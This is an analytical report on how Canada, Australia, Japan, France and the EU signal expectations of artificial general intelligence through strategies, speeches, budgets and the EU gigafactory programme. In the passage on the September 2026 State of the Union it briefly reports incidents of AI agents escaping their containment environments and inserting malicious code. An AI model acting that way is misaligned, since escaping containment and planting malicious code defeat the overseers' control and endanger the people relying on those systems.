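# Expectations of artificial general intelligence in the AI strategies of Canada, Australia, Japan, France and the European Union

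## What counts as expecting human-level AI in a government document

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the usual name for AI that would match or exceed humans at most economically useful cognitive work. Some people think it already exists, and others think it is decades away. By early 2026, some credible forecasters, including leaders of the large AI laboratories, expected it within one to four years, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the American research organisation RAND.

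Between 2023 and 2026, while developers were making such forecasts, the governments of Canada, Australia, Japan and France and the institutions of the European Union (EU) published many AI strategies, laws, defence papers, spending plans and studies of possible futures. Officials seldom said outright whether they believed the developers. Readers have to infer this from wording, spending and deadlines, and can easily read too much into a phrase.

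### Four terms that sound alike

The definition of AGI above comes from *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (2025), by Negele, Juijn and colleagues, a joint study by RAND and the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank. OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT, instead defines AGI as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, much of which is physical. The first International AI Safety Report (2025) described AGI as equalling or surpassing people on all or almost all cognitive tasks, which leaves out physical work. Negele and colleagues sort these definitions into four milestones, which machines might pass in roughly this order: AI research, science in general except for hands-on work, all cognitive work, and all work including the physical.

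The choice moves dates by decades. In one survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Two officials who both "expect human-level AI" could have dates 69 years apart in mind. (RAND's team had language models draft most of its text and then checked it, but these two figures come from a published survey.)

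Superintelligence is a higher bar than AGI. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) defines it as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Negele and colleagues found that definitions of superintelligence are even sparser than those of AGI in both research and policy, although some developers now name it as their goal.

General-purpose AI is a much lower bar than either, and the similar names cause confusion. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for models and systems that can perform a wide variety of tasks across different contexts. *International AI safety report 2025* (2025), an Australian Government web page about the first edition in that series, describes them more plainly as systems that can do many different things, like writing, coding, translating or generating images. The chatbots of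 2023 already met this definition. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so its threshold rises as models improve.

A government's choice among these words changes what it has committed itself to. The AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI, places duties on companies that provide a "general-purpose AI model", meaning one that displays significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks. Negele and colleagues point out that a model can meet that test without being capable of economically valuable labour. The duties therefore apply to products already on sale, and the legislators took no position on whether AGI will be built. If they had written "AGI" instead, the duties would not apply until somebody established that a system qualified, and the legislators would have accepted that such a system might be built.

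The second case is *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), better known by its subtitle *AI for All*, which promises to work with "frontier AI companies" against cyber and national security threats from advanced systems. "Frontier" companies are whichever ones lead at the time, so in 2030 the promise will cover that year's leaders, whatever their systems can do. It would also still apply if AI progress stopped tomorrow. The term therefore shows only that ministers take the leading companies seriously, whereas writing "superintelligence" would have shown that they took that prospect seriously.

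### Four grades, and silence

An expectation can appear in an official text in four ways. The clearest is a *dated expectation*, a statement that AI will reach a stated level by a stated time. Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, made one in 2025 when she said AI was now expected to approach human reasoning the next year. Such statements are informative because they can turn out wrong, which is probably also why officials make so few of them.

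In a *named possibility*, officials say that AGI or human-level AI may come but give no date. The statement is hard to prove wrong and does not require them to spend anything.

A *monitoring provision* is a duty, a body or a review clause that lets a government notice faster progress and respond without having predicted it. The Government of Canada ended its strategy with one, conceding that AI is "moving faster than any strategy can anticipate" and undertaking to keep reviewing and updating the plan. This is not a forecast. Sarma and colleagues compare such preparation to defence planning, where officials prepare for contingencies without first agreeing how likely they are. They want reassessment tied to observable triggers, such as AI systems completing multiweek software projects on their own or automating more than half of AI research, which gives a way to tell a strong provision from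 a weak one. Canada's clause has no trigger and no timetable. Sarma and colleagues also warn that yearly assessments would be too slow if transformative systems emerged in the late 2020s, and they note that the first International AI Safety Report needed two updates within its first year.

The hardest grade to assign is the *implied expectation*, the level of AI that a document's targets, budgets and time horizons take for granted. The Government of Canada aims to raise the share of businesses using AI from 12 per cent to 60 per cent by 2034, and help create up to 250,000 jobs through AI adoption by 2031. These targets seem to be based on a view of AI as a good tool that firms adopt gradually and that leaves people in work. That view is not strictly incompatible with AGI, because very capable systems might exist in 2031 while most small firms have yet to buy them. An implied expectation is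 always the reader's inference, so another reader may draw a different one.

The Canadian strategy runs to fifty pages and contains neither "AGI" nor "superintelligence". The way governments produce such documents could explain the omission even if ministers believe in one or both. A lead ministry usually writes the draft, then others, such as finance, labour and defence, ask for changes, and claims that any one of them cannot defend tend to be dropped. The strategy is also written for the whole public. The Government of Canada had more than 11,000 submissions to answer, and it reported that half of Canadians regard AI as a threat to humanity and that the country ranked 42nd of 47 on trust in AI systems. Because its plan depends on people trusting AI enough to use it, a minister has good reason to open with a heart specialist in Halifax and leave out machines that rival human beings, whatever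 he privately thinks. The strategy also sets targets for 2034, so it has to remain credible for several years, and a bold forecast might not.

The purpose of national AI strategies also shapes how they describe the future. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025), a content analysis of national strategies, found twelve stated objectives, centred on economic competitiveness and scientific leadership. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (2026) found a similar pattern in African strategies, which present AI first as a development opportunity and address safety unevenly, with a mostly near-term focus. *Who Can Change Course?* (2026), a review of research on AI sovereignty, offers one explanation. It cites the political scientists Bareis and Katzenbach, who characterise strategies as "performative politics", in which governments describe a future partly to bring it about.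 For example, a government that wants firms to adopt AI will describe a future in which AI is widely used in business.

Ignorance is a less likely explanation. All five governments nominated members to the panel that advised Bengio and colleagues. Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI progress up to 2030 could slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically, for instance if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. They add that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it. The nominations therefore show that each government had access to this material, but not that anyone in a cabinet read it.

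A document's failure to mention AGI is still some evidence of what a government expects, but how much depends on the kind of document. There is little reason to mention AGI in a scheme to help small manufacturers buy software. Its absence would be more telling in a study of the world in 2040 or a defence planning paper on rival powers' technology, because such documents are meant to cover unlikely and unwelcome possibilities.

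### Grading a sentence from Brussels

In its *AI Continent Action Plan* (2025), the European Commission noted that AI models had moved from processing text to reasoning and acting as agents. It wrote that the next generation of frontier models was "expected to unlock a leap in capabilities" towards AGI, which it described as able to tackle highly complex and diverse tasks, "matching human capabilities".

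The sentence comes from a communication that the Commission adopted on 9 April 2025 and addressed to the European Parliament, the member states' governments and two advisory committees. The communication states policy and has no legal force. The sentence appears in the section on AI gigafactories, EU-backed computing sites planned for training the largest models. It is therefore part of a case for spending money, which gives the Commission a motive to talk up what the money will buy.

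The European Commission defined AGI only loosely when it used the term. The definition refers to "diverse" tasks, which could mean far less than most economically useful cognitive work, and it doesn't specify whether physical work counts.

"Expected" is stronger than "may", but the Commission did not say who expects this. "Towards" matters more, because a model generation could make a leap towards AGI and land well short of it, and the statement would still be true. The Commission also gave no date. "The next generation" suggests a rough timescale, since developers had been releasing major new models every couple of years, but it does not justify attributing a specific year to the Commission.

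The last question is whether anything else in the document depends on the sentence. For the European Commission, the answer is partly yes. Immediately after the sentence, the Commission contrasted its best existing supercomputers, which have up to 25,000 advanced AI processors, with gigafactories that would have more than 100,000. A page later, it gave AGI as a reason to help companies grow. In the same passages, it gave no plan for what Europe would do if such a system arrived.

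This sentence counts as a named possibility, at the strong end of that grade because it uses the word "expected". The size of the planned sites also implies an expectation, but not a dated one. Negele and colleagues cited this sentence alongside von der Leyen's remark and concluded that the assumption of AGI arriving soon was taking hold across governments, industry and experts. Two texts from one institution seem weak evidence for the part of that conclusion about governments.

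### What each kind of source can show

The same words deserve different weight in a speech and in a law. Eight kinds of source bear on what the five governments expect.

| Kind of source | Who writes it | What it can show about belief | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | A leader and a few advisers | What the leader will say in public on a given day, sometimes with a date | Whether ministries share the view or plan around it |
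| Strategy | A lead ministry, after bargaining with others and often a public consultation | Priorities, targets and the role officials imagine for AI | Private views; whether anyone carries the plan out |
| Statute | Government lawyers and legislators | Which capabilities trigger duties, and who must review the law and when | How likely legislators think a capability is |
| Institute mandate | The ministry that funds the institute | Which risks a government will pay people to look for | Whether it expects them to find any |
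| Budget | The finance ministry and cabinet | What a government will give up other things for, and over how many years | Why it is buying: the same chips serve many purposes |
| Defence paper | Defence officials and military staff | Which threats and time horizons planners take seriously | Whatever the classified assessments contain |
| Foresight study | An in-house futures unit or invited experts | That officials have at least thought a future through | That anyone thinks it probable, or that ministers agree |
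| Independent report | Researchers outside government, sometimes at its request | What officials could have known, and how outsiders judge them | The government's own view |

Spending is ambiguous evidence that a government expects human-level AI, though it seems the firmest kind because it is costly to fake. The Government of Canada justified a public supercomputer mainly by the country's reliance on foreign providers, a reason that applies just as well if AI never gets much better. Evidence is strongest when sources with different motives support the same conclusion, such as a leader's dated remark followed by a budget line or a legal duty that would make little sense without that expectation.

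### Who runs AI policy in each place

*Policy Convergence and Divergence Across National and Within Regional AI Strategies* (2026) lists all five governments as having an AI strategy. They organise the work differently. Canada has a minister for AI, Evan Solomon, while Japan's prime minister chairs a dedicated headquarters. France writes its own strategy and, as a member of the EU, is also bound by the AI Act.

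| Government | Lead body for AI | Main document | Other key text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, with the department Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | *AI for All*, 2026 | Budget 2025 |
| Australia | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | National AI Plan, December 2025 | Proposal for mandatory guardrails, September 2024 |
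| Japan | AI Strategic Headquarters, with the Cabinet Office | AI Basic Plan, December 2025 | AI Promotion Act, May 2025 |
| France | Economy ministry, with a minister delegate for AI and digital affairs | National AI strategy, begun in 2018, third phase from February 2025 | Report of the AI Commission, March 2024 |
| European Union | European Commission, including its AI Office | *AI Continent Action Plan*, April 2025 | AI Act, 2024 |

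## Von der Leyen's claim that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, and other leaders' remarks

Ursula von der Leyen predicted on 20 May 2025 that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. She was giving a speech about the EU budget (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). The EU plans its spending about seven years at a time. Negotiators settled the current plan in 2019 and 2020, and von der Leyen wanted the next one to be more flexible. She complained that the current plan allocates 90 per cent of the money in advance, and that the flexible part had amounted to less than 4 per cent.

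AI was von der Leyen's first example of something the planners had not foreseen. During those negotiations, she said, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050", but "now we expect this to happen already next year". She added that nobody could determine where innovation would lead by the end of the next budget period, and went on to storms, floods and heatwaves.

The EU's next budget is due to run from 2028 to 2034. If von der Leyen meant her remark literally, all of that money would be spent after AI had come close to human reasoning, and one might expect her to mention jobs, tax receipts or security. She mentioned AI only once more, in a list of sectors that a new European Competitiveness Fund would support, alongside space, biotechnology and defence.

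Her case for a flexible budget holds even if the new prediction is wrong, because it depends on the old forecast having failed. The predicted date moved 24 years earlier in about five years, which is a good reason to distrust any date for AI, including the new one.

Von der Leyen also did not say who had expected 2050. The year is close to the survey median of 2047 that Sarma and colleagues cite, but that median was for machines that outperform humans at every task, a much harder milestone than approaching human reasoning. Some of the jump from 2050 to 2026 in her speech may therefore come from comparing two different milestones.

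### The Commission's sources

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL), a campaign group, asked the Commission for the evidence behind von der Leyen's claim. Combs (2025) reported in *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* that the Commission eventually handed over its sources and quotes. According to ICCL, these were statements by three chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Huang's company sells processors in bulk to AI developers, and Amodei and Altman were raising very large sums to pay for computing.

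ICCL made a second complaint, to the European Ombudsman, about the Commission's reply to an access-to-documents request. The reply included at least one link generated by ChatGPT, according to RTÉ's *ICCL files complaint against European Commission over use of ChatGPT*. A spokesperson answered that staff use AI daily under human oversight. The link does not show that anyone used a chatbot to write the speech.

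On 10 November 2025 ICCL published an open letter to von der Leyen from scientists in Europe, the UK and North America. It had 73 signatories, according to MLex's *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (2025), and more than 200 a week later, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (2025) by Shrishak and Birhane, two of the campaigners. The signatories came from psychology, sociology and ethics as well as computer science. They asked her to retract the statement, check marketing claims about AI diligently, and make sure the Commission gets independent scientific advice, according to CADE's *Scientists urge European Commission to retract “unscientific” AI claims*.

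A Czech blog post, *AI a velká očekávání (4)*, reproduces the central paragraphs of the scientists' text. The scientists called the statement that AI is nearing human reasoning "unscientific and inaccurate". They also wrote that the executives' statements were marketing, "driven by profit-motive and ideology rather than empirical evidence and formal proof", and that a Commission president who repeats them damages Europe's standing as a source of reliable knowledge.

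The complaint about sources seems right. Judging by the disclosure, the speechwriters relied on three executives from the industry that the Commission regulates. The executives had better information about unreleased models than almost anyone, which is a reason to listen to them, but they also gained from optimism, and an outsider could not separate the information from the salesmanship. The Commission could have used a source with less to gain, such as the first International AI Safety Report, which had contributions from a large international group of researchers and came out in January 2025, four months before the speech.

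However, the sources may have been right whatever their motives. A chip maker who predicts rising demand for chips may well be correct. It is also odd to ask for "formal proof" of a forecast, since nobody can prove in advance what next year's models will do, and a forecast of slow progress would fail the same test. The scientists needed evidence about AI systems to call the statement inaccurate, but the published paragraphs are mostly about the executives.

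Shrishak, who works for ICCL, and Birhane, who leads an AI accountability group at Trinity College Dublin, tried to show that the hype had consequences. They pointed to the sentence about AGI in the *AI Continent Action Plan*, to nearly €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, and to an in-house chatbot expected to cost about €7 million over three years. They also cited the EU's aim of tripling data-centre capacity within five to seven years and the 22 per cent of Ireland's electricity that data centres used in 2024.

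Most of these costs do not depend on a belief in human-level AI. The cloud contracts began years before the speech, and whether an office chatbot is worth buying depends on what it can do today. The data centres are a better example of spending that such a belief could influence, because a government that expects a leap in AI has more reason to build them quickly. But officials who expect only greater use of ordinary software by firms would also want extra capacity.

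### The Commission's reply

A Commission spokesperson said it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes the spokesperson as saying, "Responsible planning is not guessing the future, it's preparing for different scenarios." The spokesperson added that progress was faster than older forecasts had suggested, so plans should not stay tied to forecasts made five or ten years earlier.

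This is a sound planning principle, and it fits Sarma and colleagues' comparison with defence planning. Money that a government leaves unallocated in case AI improves quickly will still be useful if AI does not.

The spokesperson's explanation is harder to accept as an account of the speech, because "We expect this to happen" is a prediction in ordinary English. The spokesperson's best defence is the verb "approach", since AI could approach human reasoning in 2026 and still fall well short of human level. Some coverage missed this distinction, including MLex's summary, which reported von der Leyen as claiming that AI would *reach* human-level reasoning. Yet the Commission did not explain what approaching human reasoning would look like or set out the scenarios it was preparing for.

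The reply makes the remark weaker evidence of official expectations. In May 2025 the Commission's president said AI would approach human reasoning in 2026, but by November the Commission had replaced that expectation with something closer to a monitoring provision. Quoting the speech as the Commission's forecast without the reply would therefore be misleading. It seems more likely that a speechwriter wanted a striking example of change than that the Commission had adopted 2026 as a planning date.

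### The claim against 2026 test results

Whatever the Commission meant by the claim, 2026 is nearly over, and three tests give some idea of how close AI has come to human reasoning. All three measure reasoning in some sense, and their makers do not sell the models being tested.

ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a player can work out the rules of unfamiliar, game-like environments, all of which people can solve. When the ARC Prize Foundation released the test in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5 per cent, according to the foundation's revised figures in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 reached 30 per cent in July. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which the foundation published in September, gives two scores for the model, 62.7 per cent and 99.9 per cent. The gap comes from the harness, the software that feeds a model information and carries out its moves.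 The foundation obtained the higher score using a harness with features that OpenAI had designed to manage the model's memory of the game. It treats 62.7 per cent as the fair figure for comparing models, and it says it is not claiming that Astra is AGI.

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of research-level mathematics problems from Epoch AI, an organisation that tracks AI progress. When it launched in July 2025, two months after the speech, the best model solved about 5 per cent of the problems. QbitAI, a Chinese technology outlet, reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that Astra had scored 97.6 per cent and that Epoch considered the test saturated, or too easy to tell top models apart. The two scores come from slightly different versions of the test, because in June 2026 Epoch corrected errors that affected 42 per cent of all FrontierMath problems and the Tier 4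 set shrank from 50 problems to 43, but changes of that size could not explain the rise in scores.

METR, an American research organisation, measures how long a task AI can handle. It estimates how long skilled people need for each of a set of tasks, mostly in software, and finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put this at 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a leading model of early 2025, and at 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in the month of the scientists' letter. A later correction lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. By May 2026 METR estimated at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, but warned that its current tasks could not reliably measure longer horizons. A model with a 16-hour horizon still fails half of the tasks that take skilled people 16 hours.

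Whether von der Leyen was right depends on the meaning of "approach human reasoning", and there are at least four candidates.

| If "approach human reasoning" means | Then the claim looks | Because |
|---|---|---|
| Coming close to people's scores on hard reasoning tests | Right, by September 2026 | Astra nearly cleared FrontierMath Tier 4 and got most of the way on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Working through long tasks as dependably as a skilled person | Partly right | Task lengths have grown very fast, but METR's main measure allows a model to fail half the time |
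| Reaching AGI | Unproven | None of the three tests covers more than a small part of the work people do |
| Reasoning in the way people do | Open | A score shows that an answer is correct, and says little about how the system reached it |

The first meaning is the most natural one for a single line in a speech, and read that way, the claim has held up better than the scientists expected. They were too confident in calling it inaccurate. According to CADE's summary, they stressed that no empirical data supported predictions of imminent human-level reasoning. METR had already found that the length of tasks AI could handle was doubling about every seven months. This finding did not show that human-level reasoning was near, but it was a better reason to expect fast progress than anything an executive had said, and the Commission could have cited it.

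Von der Leyen does not deserve much credit for foresight either. In March 2026, the best models scored near zero on ARC-AGI-3, so an observer could have used the same test to declare her wrong. "Approach" is also so vague that she could have defended the claim even if AI had progressed far less that year. Any scientists who had the fourth meaning in mind, as some of the cognitive scientists may have, can reasonably say that none of these results addresses their objection.

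### Von der Leyen's borrowed forecasts

Von der Leyen had also relied on AI developers' views before her May 2025 speech. In her September 2023 State of the Union address, her yearly speech to the European Parliament, she quoted a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, calling for the "risk of extinction from AI" to be treated as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman and Amodei had signed it, as had Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected researchers in the field, which gave the statement scientific backing that the 2025 sources lacked.

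AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group, cites the 2023 speech in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* as an example of politicians adopting a story that suits the companies. The group correctly notes that Commission documents from as recently as 2021 did not list societal collapse among the risks of AI. Another possible explanation for the change is that officials learned something from ChatGPT, which came out between 2021 and 2023, and revised their list of risks.

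On 16 September 2026 von der Leyen again cited chief executives, this time to argue for slowing down. She told Parliament that the heads of the most advanced companies say it is time to slow down on "self-recursive models", systems that help to build better versions of themselves. Reuters' *EU president backs AI slowdown, to invite frontier labs for talks* (2026) quotes her as saying, "If the people developing the technology are clear, then we should be too." Amodei had called for a slower pace the week before, and Altman and Elon Musk had backed him. Reuters described her as supporting a pause, but in the quoted remarks she spoke of slowing down and pacing, which a company can do while it keeps training new models.

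The scientists' objection of 2025 applies to this speech with less force. An executive who asks his own industry to slow down appears to be arguing against his interest, though he may not be, because a slowdown can protect whichever companies are ahead when it starts, and campaigners such as ICCL have accused executives of using fear as a sales technique. This time von der Leyen also cited incidents that a regulator can investigate for itself. According to Help Net Security's *Self-improving AI should slow down, von der Leyen tells EU lawmakers* (2026), she referred to AI agents that had escaped the environments meant to contain them or had inserted malicious code.

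Her expectations had also become more concrete. She said that models now in development "will allow hacking on a level we never thought possible", and that hostile states or groups would have them soon, whereas her earlier claim had compared AI with human reasoning. The new prediction comes close to having a date because the models already exist in some form, although "soon" is vague. Evaluators can also test models' hacking ability, so everyone could see if she turned out to be wrong. She described self-improving models as a danger that had begun to appear, but gave no date for anything worse.

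The measures she announced were modest compared with the warning. *State of the Union 2026* (2026), the European Commission's list of commitments from the speech, includes a meeting with the main frontier laboratories and continued work with like-minded partners on model evaluation, verification and early warning. Help Net Security noted that von der Leyen gave no date for the meeting, while the Commission's plans for using AI in health, transport, farming, manufacturing, and defence and space were due in November.

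Most of what von der Leyen wanted from AI in 2026 was ordinary. She spoke of hospital wards and energy grids, and of "creating the value that AI has not yet delivered". She said she would like her doctor to have instant AI access to the relevant data but did not want a robot to tell her whether she had cancer. The same speech described AI as powerful enough to frighten its makers, though it had yet to deliver much value. Both can be true because hospitals take years to adopt software, while hackers can start using it the same day.

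She also told Parliament that Europe need not develop the frontier technology itself to get the most value from it. Soares and Jahangir (2026), in *What Von der Leyen’s State of the Union Means for Europe’s Tech*, called this a major shift from 2025, when she had described European AI as essential to the continent's future independence. The shift looks smaller in the context of the whole speech, because she also said that Europe needs more computing power and, for national security, its own AI capabilities. She compared AI to the printing press, which people far from its inventor could buy and use, and her claim about value makes sense if that comparison holds. Relying on it is riskier if a few companies end up controlling systems that can do most office work, because those companies could then decide who uses the systems and at what price.

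### Remarks by French, German and Canadian leaders

Jean-Noël Barrot, the French foreign minister, had made a similar point in August 2026 at the yearly meeting of Medef, France's largest employers' federation. "Gaining the upper hand in AI potentially means gaining the upper hand everywhere else," he said, as The National reported. He warned of a "kill switch", meaning that whoever controls the leading models could pressure Europe by cutting off or restricting its access. The US government had recently raised this concern in Europe by abruptly ordering Anthropic to restrict foreign access to its most advanced models.

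Barrot's remark contains no forecast of human-level AI, but it implies that he expects more than a useful tool, since he describes a technology that brings the upper hand "everywhere else". He qualifies this with "potentially". A person can also fear a cut-off, or worry about foreign providers as Canada does, without believing in AGI. Von der Leyen spoke to the same employers and called AI "one of the most powerful productivity levers that we have". About three weeks later, she warned Parliament about self-improving models. What leaders say about AI seems to depend a good deal on their audience.

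Europe's boldest claim may have come from Karsten Wildberger, the German minister for digital affairs, whose government is not among the five covered here but who helps make EU policy with other ministers. In a 2025 speech on digital sovereignty, he said that machines had for the first time surpassed humans in "what previously made us unique: our intelligence". Shrishak and Birhane, who quote him, object that he offered no evidence. Taken literally, his claim goes well beyond von der Leyen's that AI would approach human reasoning in 2026. It is probably rhetoric, since he did not define intelligence, and it is not evidence of a German timeline.

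Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, took a quite different tone when he launched the national AI strategy at Toronto General Hospital in June 2026. In *Prime Minister Carney launches Canada’s new national artificial intelligence strategy*, he calls AI "the defining technology of our era" and says it will certainly transform people's lives. He also quoted Pope Leo's warning that humanity has never had such power over itself. He did not claim anywhere in the speech that AI will match human abilities, with or without a date.

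Carney listed deepfakes, unsafe chatbots, disinformation, loss of privacy and dependence on foreign suppliers as risks. He named Hinton, Bengio and Richard Sutton as Canadian researchers behind today's systems, but did not mention that Hinton and Bengio had signed the extinction statement that von der Leyen quoted in 2023. He presented the researchers as a source of national pride, and a hospital was perhaps the wrong place to raise their warnings.

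In all his examples, a person is in charge. A farmer needs a manager with AI expertise to decide how much to plant and water, a factory owner needs a specialist to keep the machines running smoothly, and surgeons become more precise with a tool that did not exist five years earlier. He mentioned how new the tool was to show how quickly AI changes, but that pace also makes the strategy's jobs target less certain than he made it sound.

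Carney also credited Evan Solomon, his AI minister, with observing that people too often talk about AI as if it were an end in itself, and he included the developers in that criticism. The remark fits a government that distrusts the industry's grander language, which von der Leyen has repeatedly borrowed. The two leaders differ less in practice. Carney promised to expand Canada's AI Safety Institute so that it can evaluate models and track emerging risks. Three months later, he was in the chamber in Strasbourg when von der Leyen named Canada as a partner for the same kind of work.

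## The European Commission's AI plans and the gigafactories

Six weeks before von der Leyen's May 2025 remark, which committed no funding, the European Commission used a similar claim in its *AI Continent Action Plan* to argue for building AI gigafactories. It expected the next frontier models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)", and it wanted Europe to have the facilities to train such models.

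The Commission acknowledged that developers had found cheaper ways to train models, but said frontier models still need vast amounts of computing power. It predicted that models would keep getting more complex as they moved towards AGI. It considered Europe's best public supercomputers suited to the current generation of models, but thought leading the next would require much larger sites. The mention of AGI makes the next generation sound worth leading, but the case for larger sites doesn't depend on it. As long as larger models need larger computers, Europe would need such sites to train them, even if the models were only somewhat better than current ones.

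The Commission mentioned AGI one other time, to support a request for capital. It wanted investment funds to back companies that develop new models, and it wanted public buyers, whose purchases amount to over 15 per cent of EU GDP, to favour European suppliers in critical sectors. European officials had wanted both for years, for reasons unrelated to AI.

Nobody seems to have checked the technical argument closely. The gigafactories were to train models with "hundreds of trillions of parameters", the adjustable numbers in which a model stores what it has learned. DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla paper gave developers a rule of thumb of about 20 words or word fragments of training text per parameter, and training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each word or fragment. By that rule, a model with 100 trillion parameters needs about 10³⁰ operations, which would take 100,000 chips more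 than 900 years. Developers can greatly reduce the computation by building models that use only a small share of their parameters at a time, so the figure isn't impossible, but it doesn't seem to come from any calculation of what the sites could do.

### Data, skills and adoption

Most of the plan has nothing to do with AGI. Outside the computing chapter, the Commission's main worry was that only 13.5 per cent of EU companies had adopted AI in 2024. The plan's success stories are a Spanish textile firm that uses cameras to catch faults in its fabric and a German company that gets more energy out of biogas. The Commission wanted countries to pool their language data, partly because removing language barriers might raise trade within the EU by up to €360 billion. It also planned an AI Skills Academy, and cited a survey that found 61 per cent of adult workers would need new skills because of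 AI but only 15 per cent had received any training.

These chapters imply much lower expectations of AI than the sentence about AGI does, since retraining makes most sense if people will still be doing the work. The Commission also wanted data-centre capacity to meet the needs of businesses and public administrations by 2035. If AI matched people at most cognitive work well before then, nobody today could predict those needs. Different teams probably wrote the computing chapter and the others, and nobody had to reconcile them.

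The European Commission's *Apply AI Strategy*, published in October 2025, deals with adoption. The Commission wrote that AI was advancing "at an unprecedented pace" and would reshape industries and the public sector. It set out measures for sectors from healthcare to farming, with about €1 billion in funding. Under the strategy's "AI first" policy, organisations should consider AI as a possible solution whenever they make strategic decisions. Shrishak and Birhane object that this pushes AI on people regardless of merit. The policy is milder than its name suggests, because the Commission also said organisations should weigh the technology's benefits and risks.

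Through the strategy's Frontier AI Initiative, the Commission wants to bring Europe's leading companies and researchers together to build advanced models. This shows that it doesn't want Europe only to buy AI developed elsewhere. But the whole strategy's funding, spread across about a dozen sectors, is no more than a quarter of the cost of one gigafactory. A government could also fund such an initiative without having any view about AGI.

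### Who pays for the gigafactories

In February 2025 von der Leyen announced a facility to mobilise €20 billion for up to five gigafactories. By the time the call for bids opened on 30 July 2026, the number had risen to seven. The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost* reports funding of up to €10 billion from the EU and national governments and at least €20 billion from private investors. *Sliby vs. realita*, on the Czech technology site Lupa.cz, describes this as a cut in the Commission's contribution from €20 billion to €10 billion. That comparison is loose, because the Commission had always counted on private money for part of the original €20 billion.

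The buyer is the European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), through which the EU and participating countries acquire supercomputers. Gigafactories were outside its original mission, so the Council of the EU amended the undertaking's founding regulation in January 2026. Eighteen member states, including France, have agreed to buy alongside EuroHPC JU.

Neither EuroHPC nor the participating governments will own any of the sites. Under EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026), a consortium finances, builds and runs each gigafactory, at an estimated cost of at least €4–5 billion. EuroHPC and the participating governments then buy computing time for five years. The EU's share can't exceed 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment, and national governments must at least match it. The Commission had suggested direct grants in the Action Plan. Open Future's *The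 shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) describes the new arrangement as guaranteed demand. This is a fair summary, because the public purchases are meant to reassure investors that the machines will be used.

Only €1 billion of the EU's planned €5 billion is firm. The rest depends on the 2028–2034 budget, which von der Leyen was discussing when she made her remark about human reasoning. A large site would have €200 million in firm funding from the EU and the same amount from national governments, together at most a tenth of its estimated cost.

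The planned sites have also shrunk since the Action Plan, which promised more than 100,000 advanced processors at each. EuroHPC split the call into four medium sites and three large ones, and divided each project into two phases. A large site can open with 40,000 chips and needs 100,000 only in the second phase, which depends on the next budget. A medium site can open with 25,000, about as many as JUPITER, the German supercomputer that is Europe's most powerful for AI.

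Even these numbers overstate the number of physical chips, because EuroHPC counts in equivalents of the H100, which Nvidia announced in 2022. Bidders must install current technology, and a newer Nvidia chip can do the work of two or more H100s, so a site with "100,000" might hold fewer than 50,000 physical chips. The rules may also be getting stricter. Economía Digital's *Bruselas endurece las reglas de las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported in November that Brussels was demanding more powerful chips, which would push bidders towards Nvidia's most expensive products. Consortia may build beyond the minimum, but they will get no extra EU money for it.

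### A call with a moving deadline

Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said that officials had expected four or five gigafactory candidates, but that 77 projects for 60 locations came forward in 2025, according to ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026). These were expressions of interest, which require little of a company, and actual bids have been slower to appear.

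The Commission first planned to open the call in the last quarter of 2025. That December, Virkkunen moved the opening to January or February because officials were still working on the legal framework, according to Orru's *EU startet Ausschreibung für KI-Gigafabriken Anfang 2026*. The call opened at the end of July, with bids due on 12 November. In October the Commission pushed the deadline to 3 December. Unnamed sources in Infobae's *Bruselas aplaza al 3 de diciembre la convocatoria para las gigafactorías* (2026) said that nobody had yet submitted a bid. Bidders on projects this size often wait until the last days, so the lack of bids is less worrying than it sounds.

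The two groups of sites now have different deadlines. On 5 November EuroHPC gave bidders for the medium sites until 4 February 2027, so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). On 25 November it moved the deadline for the large sites again, to 30 December, according to ECO's *Futura gigafábrica de IA recebe autorização para ligação à rede elétrica* (2026). The next day the Portuguese government guaranteed its candidate site a grid connection of up to 260 megavolt-amperes, so at least one government is preparing as if the sites will be built. The Commission still expects to choose winners in early 2027 and see construction start that year, according to El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE*.

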